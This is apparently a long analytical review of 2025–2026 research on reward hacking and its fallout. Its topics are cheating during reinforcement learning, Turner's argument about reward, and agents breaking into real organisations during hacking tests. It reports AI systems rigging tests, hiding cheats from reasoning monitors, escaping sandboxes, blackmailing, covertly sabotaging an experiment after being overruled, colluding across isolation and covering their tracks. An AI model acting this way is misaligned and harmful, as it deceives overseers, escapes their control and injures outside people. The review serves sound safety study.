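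Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke the wider misalignment by telling the model that cheating would be "terrible and evil" while still rewarding it for cheating. The cheating dipped and then returned, but the model still didn't become malicious. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, which appeared when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behavior. Yudelson and Ivanov warn that their RL may have been too weak. They also think it plausible that the documents in the earlier experiments had trained models to associate cheating with bad character.

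Anthropic's follow-up is less reassuring. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much more capable model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's production training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. But it seemed aligned when no grader was in view or when cheating offered no reward.

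Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack in the same simulations. That comparison is the best evidence so far that cheating in training can cause serious misconduct later. But Anthropic used tasks it knew were hackable, so the experiment shows what careless training could do, not what happened at any particular company.

| Study | How the model learned to cheat | What else it did |
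|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or instructions, then RL on Anthropic's coding tasks | Broad misalignment, including sabotage |
| Golechha and colleagues | The same method with open models and tasks | Some misalignment, mostly on one or two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | RL only, with no hints | Almost nothing beyond cheating |
| Qi and colleagues | RL on 80 hackable production environments | Severe misconduct for reward, apparent alignment otherwise |

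Optimists can take some comfort from the last two rows, because a model that learns to cheat does not necessarily behave badly in general. In *RL creates split personas*, one commenter compares the effect to addiction, which can override a person's usual character in some situations and leave it alone in others. But this kind of problem is harder to catch. One takeaway accompanying the Hacker-Opus results is that it is very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything is wrong.

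### Broken training tasks

If faulty tasks teach models to cheat, developers may only need better tasks. 1a3orn, who is comparatively optimistic about alignment, gives the most detailed version of this explanation in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026).

Faulty tasks matter because they can make cheating pay off more than honest work in training. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task passes with probability *p*, a cheating attempt passes with probability *q*, and a pass earns a reward of 1. The average rewards are then *p* and *q*, so training favors cheating whenever *q* is larger than *p*. On a broken task, where no honest attempt can pass, *p* is zero, so training favors any cheat that has a chance of passing.

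Even careful people write many broken tasks. Experts wrote and reviewed FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, for the research group Epoch AI, which later found errors in about a third of the official solutions. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and found that 18.8 percent of the audited tasks had tests that checked for features the instructions never mentioned. FrontierMath was not meant for training, but 1a3orn guesses that it is of higher quality than most of the tasks companies train on.

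Developers have known about leaky tasks for years and have presumably been repairing them, which leaves the question of why agents still cheat. 1a3orn answers that training tasks often lack a realistic user. A stuck engineer can tell a manager that the job is impossible or that the request makes no sense. A model that does this in training earns no reward if the task has no simulated user.

Some tasks do reward a model for admitting defeat, for example when the file it is supposed to edit doesn't exist. But the model discovers such problems quickly. If no task rewards giving up after hours of work, the model may learn that giving up late is never rewarded. 1a3orn admits having no direct evidence that simulated users are this poor.

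In an accident that fits the explanation, UK AISI gave a model a misconfigured task that was impossible to solve. CyberScoop reported that the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. But models also cheated on AISI tasks that had a proper solution, so the task at hand doesn't have to be impossible for a model to cheat, and the habit can come from earlier training.

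The experiments support 1a3orn on the main point. Closing the loopholes worked for MacDiarmid's team, and Hacker-Opus attacked outsiders only after training on hackable tasks. Removing the cheating afterwards works less well. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a study 1a3orn describes, researchers told a model that it could special-case incorrect tests, collected its solutions and discarded every one that did so. A new model trained on the remaining honest solutions still cheated far more than normal. Apparently, a model can learn to cheat from reasoning that leans toward cheating, even when the final answer is honest.

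1a3orn had thought many of these causes were obvious but didn't write them down, assuming that people at AI companies already knew about them. An unrecorded expectation counts for little as a forecast. But 1a3orn still concedes that even "addict-like behavior is evidence against the general ease of steering AIs".

1a3orn also offers a bet, which can be tested only if companies share some of the tasks on which they train their models. Given an unbiased sample of 10 or 20 percent of those tasks, a group of four to ten people could probably work out within a month or two why the models misbehave. If they still couldn't account for the cheating, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

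### One careless company

Another explanation is that OpenAI is mostly to blame. It trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up clicks, released o3 while the model was still making up sources, and ran the test during which its models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, by contrast, tries to give Claude values of its own and explains its rules. If OpenAI's culture were the problem, other companies' models should mostly behave well.

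The UK AISI rates give this explanation only limited support, because the gap between the companies is too small for cheating to be one company's problem. OpenAI's three models cheated in 12.7 percent of runs on average, about one and a half times the average of about 8.5 percent for Anthropic's two.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was rigging tests in the same months that o3 was inventing sources. Greenblatt's complaints were mainly about Anthropic's models, and some people told him that overselling was less of a problem in OpenAI's coding agent. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its highest-risk RL after looking at what its training data was teaching its models. It also mentions three tests in which a Claude model started hacking outside systems. One writer who had blamed OpenAI in July 2026 later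 conceded that the prediction that Claude was better had failed.

OpenAI could still be more careless than its rivals, but that can't explain why another company that advertises its caution, and has tried a different way of teaching values, has the same kind of problem.

### Training too close to the limit

Perhaps developers are pushing their models too hard. A model learns most from tasks at the edge of its competence, which 1a3orn describes as tasks it will probably fail on a single try but pass at least once in 64 tries.

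The arithmetic for broken tasks applies here too. If an honest attempt passes about once in 64 tries, *p* is about 1.6 percent, and a cheat that works only 10 percent of the time is rewarded more than six times as often. If the honest attempt passed one time in four, the same cheat would be rewarded less than half as often as the honest attempt. On this account, easier tasks would make models more honest even if the loopholes remained.

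1a3orn adds a more speculative mechanism. Anthropic's researchers have found a pattern of internal activity that works like desperation. It becomes active when a model keeps failing, and it makes cheating more likely. A model that trains mostly on tasks near the limit of its ability may spend much of its training in this state. When it finds an honest solution, training would also strengthen the desperate reasoning that preceded it.

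One reader objected that an intelligent system should look for unusual methods when the normal ones fail. On this view, the problem is what the model is willing to try. 1a3orn replied that desperation feels different from thinking outside the box, because it is a frantic search that loses sight of the task's purpose.

Golechha and colleagues' comparison runs are a partial test of 1a3orn's idea. They gave some models the same RL on the same tasks but with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model became significantly more misaligned when it could cheat than when it couldn't, which suggests that loopholes matter more than the amount of RL. The result for the smaller model was less clear, because even the version trained without loopholes drifted slightly toward misalignment. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same kind of task, one at a success rate of 1 in 64 and the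 other at 1 in 4, and compare how often they cheat.

A model's ability probably matters too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that small models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for cheats. Marks expected something like this in 2023, when he argued that training can reward a trick only once a model is capable of it. But Prime Intellect found that RL can amplify even a cheat that a model almost never used at first, though this takes longer.

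If hard tasks are part of the problem, companies could use easier ones, but they choose hard tasks because their models learn the most from them. A company that switched to easier tasks could fall behind its competitors, so commercial pressure would work against alignment.

### Does blaming the tasks help the optimists?

The evidence best fits the explanation that models learn to cheat because training rewards it. This supports Pope's 2023 advice not to reward AIs for bad actions and makes some pessimistic readings less likely. If training on sound tasks prevents the attacks, then they didn't result from a ruthlessness inherent in intelligence.

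But an optimist who blames only bad environments also concedes that companies haven't managed to fix them, despite strong commercial reasons to do so. The condition in Pope's advice therefore remains unmet. This explanation is consistent with the claim that alignment would be easy under good conditions, but not with the claim that it would come by default, because the default includes the tasks that companies actually use.

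How much this matters depends on whether developers can meet the condition later. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at obeying an instruction not to cheat, which suggests that developers can improve. One would expect this improvement under Patel's commercial version of alignment by default, at least where cheating annoys paying customers.

Preventing cheating also appears to get harder as models become more capable. Yudelson and Ivanov built one set of tasks so that no single cheat would work on all of them. They thought they had succeeded until GPT-OSS replaced bash, the program that ran the tests, with a dummy that always reported success. They were experts in reward hacking, and a company buying thousands of tasks from outside suppliers will miss more cheats than they did. The Hacker-Opus researchers say that their industry has no general solution, although Anthropic puts significant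 effort into preventing and detecting reward hacks in its normal training.

This evidence weakens Belrose and Pope's essay less than it weakens the default claim, because the essay already implied that faulty scoring would produce cheating. But Hacker-Opus is a problem for their argument from simulated testing. It behaved well in most of the simulations its makers would normally have used to judge it, and misbehaved where it detected a grader to satisfy.

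### Fewer shortcuts, or fewer that anyone can see?

Developers who measure cheating by reading what a model writes can be misled, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut.

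According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Over the same period, signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of cheats that it never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

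If the model had cheated 100 times at the start and the 26 percent rise applied to all its cheats, it would have cheated 126 times at the end. The cheats it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and those it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to disappear in the other run. The experiment was small and not part of any product, but it shows the hidden cheating that Mowshowitz had warned Patel about.

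Models can also learn to cheat silently without such a penalty. Golechha and colleagues found more silent cheating when they used a strong KL penalty, which keeps a model's answers close to those it gave before training. The model would work on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submit a cheat. UK AISI found that models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

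Falling cheating rates are therefore more convincing when the test doesn't rely on the model's own account. On Anthropic's impossible tasks, a pass proves that the model cheated, whatever it wrote. Mythos Preview's lower rates on those tasks show a real improvement in its behavior on the test, but they would be stronger evidence of alignment if researchers could rule out that it had recognized the tasks as tests. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, at points during their training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, and a model that does this may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading.

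## Did Alex Turner's claim about reward survive reward hacking?

Turner's claim survived in the sense he meant it. In 2022 he argued that RL would not normally produce a system whose main goal is reward itself. Coding agents that rig their tests don't refute this, because a model can rig a test without caring about reward. But a 2026 experiment found that models' beliefs about what their graders reward affect their behavior, which is closer to what he doubted. By then he had already said publicly that he thought reward optimization was more likely than he once had.

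### What Turner claimed in 2022

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) responded to people who assumed that a smart enough system trained by RL would try to maximize its reward. A standard RL textbook took this view, and Turner himself had held it even after writing a PhD thesis on RL theory. He later named Yudkowsky as having forecast disaster on this basis.

Turner objected that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it, without thereby becoming the model's goal. In his words, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at that moment, so training strengthens its tendency to put trash in cans. If the robot later learns about the button, it could press the button itself, but Turner saw no reason to expect this because training has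 never strengthened acting for the sake of the button. He added that evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making that their main aim.

Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. He did not call such agents impossible, but he expected capable agents to care about reward somewhat, but not primarily. He wrote that he had not yet analyzed what happens when developers apply RL to an existing language model.

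In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which make actions that scored well more likely without planning ahead. Critics thought the original claim was too broad. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) recounts an argument by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. But Turner added the note 19 months before o3's release, and in it he named PPO, a method companies have used on language models, so the note did not justify ignoring how those models behave.

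Turner was attacking a position that others held. He later reported that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had presented it at an alignment workshop and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. One reader suggested that Bengio meant only that training searches for a high-scoring model, which doesn't imply that the model itself wants a high score. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that the model itself would want one.

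### The reply of December 2025

After language models began cheating on coding tasks, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking" had covered two different behaviors since a 2016 paper defined the term:

- **Reward optimization:** the model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number.
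- **Specification gaming:** the model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test answers into its code.

His essay was about reward optimization, he wrote, while almost everything people had since observed was specification gaming.

His main evidence was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model, step by step, toward modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken. This is good evidence that the model had little tendency to tamper, but weaker evidence about later models, which have had more RL.

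The study also did not test for a model that leaves the reward function alone but chooses actions because they will earn reward. Turner counts this as reward optimization too, and he admitted nobody had experimental data on it. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Given these doubts, he was too confident when he wrote in one version of the reply that language models are not trying to maximize their reward signals. In another version he added "as best we can tell".

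Turner also uses an exchange with the researcher John Wentworth as evidence of what he had meant in his essay. Wentworth had criticized Turner's account of how to train an AI that cares about diamonds because it did not explain why the AI wouldn't game its specification. Turner often cites the essay, but he did not cite it in response to Wentworth. He argues that he would have done so if it had been about specification gaming.

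That inference is reasonable but not strong, since he could have left the essay out for other reasons. The essay's examples are better evidence because anyone can check them. They include a robot that might seize its reward button and a person who might travel across the world for cocaine, but none is about a robot that sweeps the trash under a rug.

### What he conceded

Turner drafted a post admitting that some of his essay's empirical predictions had been wrong, but then decided that those predictions had not been about specification gaming. He disclosed the draft himself and mostly declined to blame readers for the confusion, saying that it was his job to communicate clearly. Both facts weigh against the suspicion that he talked himself out of an admission.

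Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began seeking it early in RL, before it had a concept of reward. The argument fails for language models because they are trained on text about reward and RL before their own RL begins. RL can then strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has.

This was one of three reasons he gave for thinking reward optimization was more likely than he had thought in 2022. Another was that models may have learned from their training data that smart AIs seek reward, and may act accordingly. The third was that he now thought alignment was much easier, so he expected developers could make a model prioritize reward without much trouble if they wanted to.

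### Two predictions

Turner still predicted that RL would not turn a model into a reward optimizer spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if someone published a credible result showing a system that meets three conditions:

1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks.
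2. This behavior comes from standard RL, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

His second prediction concerns whether RL alone can cause this. It would fail if the first prediction failed and researchers also did at least one of three things: replicated the result in a model trained on no text about AI, showed that it persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or showed by a credible analysis that it came from RL and not from imitation.

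Few claims in this dispute are so precise, but the third condition makes the first prediction harder to disprove than the claim it is supposed to test. The 2022 definition required only a reliable preference for reward over the task and did not mention influencing the signal. A model that worked out what its grader would reward and delivered it at the task's expense could fit that definition without contradicting Turner's prediction.

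### Is there a clear line between the two behaviors?

One commenter on the reply brought up a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that the measured time was zero. The commenter thought this looked more like reward optimization than specification gaming, but wasn't sure, and suspected that the distinction might not be natural. Another participant answered that the timer supplies an input to the reward function, much as a camera does, so overwriting it is still specification gaming, but agreed that there are probably edge cases.

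Other commenters doubted that the distinction matters much. One thought that o3's goal is to "solve the task", where "the task" is closer to what training rewards than to what people intend. The commenter argued that if this trend continued, RL could become unsafe for reasons similar to those for pure reward optimization. Another pointed out that a model in ordinary use probably has no reward signal to overwrite. A third replied that the difference would still affect the plans of developers, who would need to put more effort into protecting the reward function from a true reward optimizer.

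Even people sympathetic to Turner use the terms differently. Olli Järviniemi, who ranked *Reward is not the optimization target* among the best posts of its year, considers Claude 3.7's test-rigging an example of reward-seeking, but he sees no conflict with the essay's main point. According to *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026), Byrnes has argued that o3's cheating and lying isn't reward hacking at all.

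By early 2026 people also disagreed about whether anyone had observed a model that seeks reward. In January, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reported that signs of similar motivations were starting to appear. In March, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reported no known reward-seekers. Counting instances of cheating could not settle the disagreement, because models with different motives can cheat in the same way.

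### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published a way to tell some of these motives apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reasoned that if a model is trying to please its grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behavior. Their method has three steps:

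1. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In these, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. They train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each one uses list comprehensions.

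The result is a "grader gap":

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers made the two preferences conflict because a model given only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. They described the conflict in training documents rather than in the prompt, where a capable model may recognize it as a test.

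The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

They then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, of an RL run for o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

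Another test involved honesty. To get the access it needed for a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
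|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early model and about 68 in the late one. The late model had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Its behavior changed so much because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying official reports, showed a similar pattern.

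Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In the cheating version of GPT-OSS 120b, the average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Turner is right that reward hacking and reward-seeking are different, but training that produces reward hacking may also increase reward-seeking.

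The study has several weaknesses. Its evidence of an increase during training comes from a single RL run and was mixed on the most realistic coding test. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the results were reliable. A simpler version of the experiment, with the conflicting preferences in the prompt, showed no consistent increase from the early checkpoint to the late one. The researchers think the models' reasoning about being tested distorted those results. That is plausible, but it means the main finding depends on one method.

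The lack of safety training matters too. One commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the LessWrong version of the study, expected a model with such training to favor OpenAI's preferences over the grader's, but noted that the ordinary GPT-OSS 120b, which had received safety training, also leaned toward the grader.

The commenter also quoted Anthropic's findings about Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being graded, the model did less of what graders reward, but the changes were mostly in style and presentation. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behavior.

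### Do the results refute Turner's predictions?

They don't, mainly because most of the tests did not offer the choice in his first condition. In the honesty test, the model that broke its promise completed the task. In the coding-style tests, the code could work equally well in either style.

In one example that does fit, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint answered 4. But the researchers say they hand-picked that transcript. Across their targeted tests, the two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts, well below Turner's 70 percent.

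The study comes closer to meeting his second condition, because the tendency grew during a real RL run and the documents never showed a model pleasing its grader. It does not meet the third. The models sometimes searched for the grading program and read it, but the study measured how far they conformed to the grader, not whether they tampered with it.

Hacker-Opus, the model that attacked outside companies in simulations after Anthropic trained it on hackable tasks, may be a better candidate. Turner's conditions don't settle whether RL on tasks chosen because they were hackable counts as "standard". Even if it does, a critic would have to show that the model chooses reward over completing the task more than 70 percent of the time and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

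The July study counts against Turner's December 2025 description of the evidence. Giving models a new belief about which quotation marks the grader preferred changed how they wrote code, which should not have happened if they had only learned particular tricks for passing tests. This still doesn't show that they value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else. Turner had allowed in 2022 that agents would care about reward to some extent, but he expected them to care relatively weakly. In these tests, that concern often outweighed the wishes of users and developers.

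### Did Turner move the goalposts?

The case against Turner is weak on the four tests for goalpost-moving. In his essay, he argued that reward optimization was unlikely, but he did not say that models would refrain from cheating. He even predicted that an agent would come to pursue something that had accompanied reward in training, and passing tests is a good example. The accusation is at least aimed at the right person, since Turner made both the original claim and the later defense.

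He had also drawn most of the distinction beforehand, through his examples and definition of a reward optimizer. The definition is less clear than he suggests, because an agent that rigs its tests also gets reward without completing the task. But if an agent cheats only when it can't find an honest solution, that doesn't show that it prefers reward to the task. Critics had some reason to read the essay more broadly than he intended, but they haven't shown that he changed its meaning afterwards.

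Turner's new account makes predictions that could fail, even if the third condition makes the first one too hard to disprove. He also said publicly that he had become less confident.

Turner's claim that reward does not automatically become a model's goal is still sound. His forecast that RL-trained models won't primarily pursue reward has not been refuted, but the evidence for it is weaker than it was in 2022. Neither claim implies that RL-trained models will do what their developers intend, so anyone who cited the essay as a reason not to worry about cheating has more to retract than Turner does.

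## Were misbehavior in agentic tests and the 2026 break-ins explained away?

Anthropic made the clearest attempt to explain away a break-in. In July 2026 it described three attacks by its models as mainly operational failures, but it withdrew that judgment six weeks later. Other people offered similar explanations, but critics haven't shown that any of them had earlier promised that alignment would be easy.

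### The staged tests of 2025

Anthropic's 2025 tests involved fictional victims. In the best-known scenario, a model managing an invented company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's summary of the results for 16 models. Models from every major developer in the study showed some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic wrote that this behavior came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning".

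In Anthropic's original report, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the rates do not estimate how an office assistant would normally behave.

Critics also objected to the methods used in research on AI scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper from UK AISI, compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The paper warned that AI researchers could repeat all three mistakes.

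Another objection was that the models might have recognized the story as a test and played along. Anthropic checked this by having Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was being tested. That counts against the objection, although a model's statement about its situation may not reflect what drives its behavior.

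Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) conceded part of the criticism in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which tested newer models in new scenarios. They had deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were studying, so they warned against using the failure rates to rank models. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never hid any in 200 runs between them.

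Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model that most often wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this and in 4 of the other 8. The suspicion therefore made little visible difference, though 20 runs are too few to be sure.

In 2025, "it was only a test" was a fair reply to anyone who treated a test's blackmail rate as a forecast of real behavior. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also says later Claude models almost never fail the original tests. But Lynch and colleagues point to a similar real case. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

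### Real outsiders in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 also began in tests, but the agents attacked real companies and people. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated without taking payment from OpenAI. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. This surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who had expected to find that a few agents had got out.

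Cotra had also been wrong to assume that the agents wanted to steal the answer keys to their tasks. They had worked out a cheat that would recover the answer to any task in the test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn something, often after other agents had pressed them to. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. Cotra thought the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to an AI takeover.

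OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth, which the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

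All four cases came from hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
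| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Described the signs as part of the simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not analyzed this case in depth by September |

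The harm was limited. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. The public registry removed the package within an hour.

The British government's test differed in that the testers had deliberately left internet access on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

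In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's September report says that in its own four cases Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. That claim doesn't cover the British test, which the report left for later. In that test, the same model covered up what it had done, and one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

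UK AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concludes that attacks on real targets are a problem for several developers. It cites a notice from Meta about an outside test of its model Muse Spark 1.1 and a report that Google's model had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems. It also cites OpenAI's notice about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published that notice on a page called *Misalignment Reports and Notices*, so the company did not treat the attack as purely a security matter.

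### Was it still only a test?

All of these break-ins involved outsiders, so they were not "only a test" in that sense. A better defense is that agents behave this way only when given a hacking task. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* likewise argued that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's hacks would have happened "without prompting".

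That is true, but it leaves out that the testers' prompts asked for attacks on practice systems, not on other people's systems.

UK AISI admits that it never told its agents not to attack real people over the internet. It says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The testers had themselves relied on a modest kind of alignment by default, which did not hold.

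The break-ins also partly support Belrose and Pope's 2023 argument that developers can foresee dangerous behavior by testing models in simulations, because the behavior did show up in tests. But Anthropic's earliest case dates from January 2026, and nobody noticed it until August. The company's separate pre-release alignment checks gave no warning of anything so serious, because none had combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

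### Testing the simulation excuse

The most sympathetic explanation is that the models thought no real people were involved. In July Anthropic said this belief was arguably reasonable, since it had told the models they had no internet access. If that explanation is right, a model should stop once it learns that real people are involved. Researchers can test this prediction, so the explanation is more than an excuse.

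Opus 4.7 had already failed the test on its own, because it recognized that the company was real and carried on. It wrongly assumed that the company was a permitted target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often, so a misunderstanding about permission explains its conduct fairly well.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

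Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. These copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to be a likely sign of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labeled new evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its steps. In 72 percent it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real.

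Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, the answer was yes up to 88 percent of the time. Some 180 steps later, the figure was about 15 percent. The evidence had not weakened in between, so the plan seems to have shaped the model's interpretation of it.

The researchers replayed the moment of decision with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then mentioned 88 percent of the time that its target might be real, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, whether the hints pointed to a real system or a fake one.

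One experiment did support the excuse that the model thought it was in a simulation. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was a live host on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Järviniemi and colleagues got a less comforting result when they replayed the British incident. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. They took the summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran each version 25 times in a simulator without internet access and counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

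After about four of the clarifications, the model usually acknowledged, if asked, that continuing would be harmful and outside the task's scope, but even with all 16 in place it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, but knowing that the victim was real did not, so the maintainer's safety depended on someone having thought to forbid that particular attack.

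The two teams' results may differ because of where they put the information. Anthropic's decisive line came directly before the model's next step, while the British clarifications were part of a long summary of earlier work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three more steps since. Once the model was pursuing a plan, older information influenced it less. If a few steps of ordinary work can weaken a reminder, developers can't rely on reminders.

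### How far does the replay generalize?

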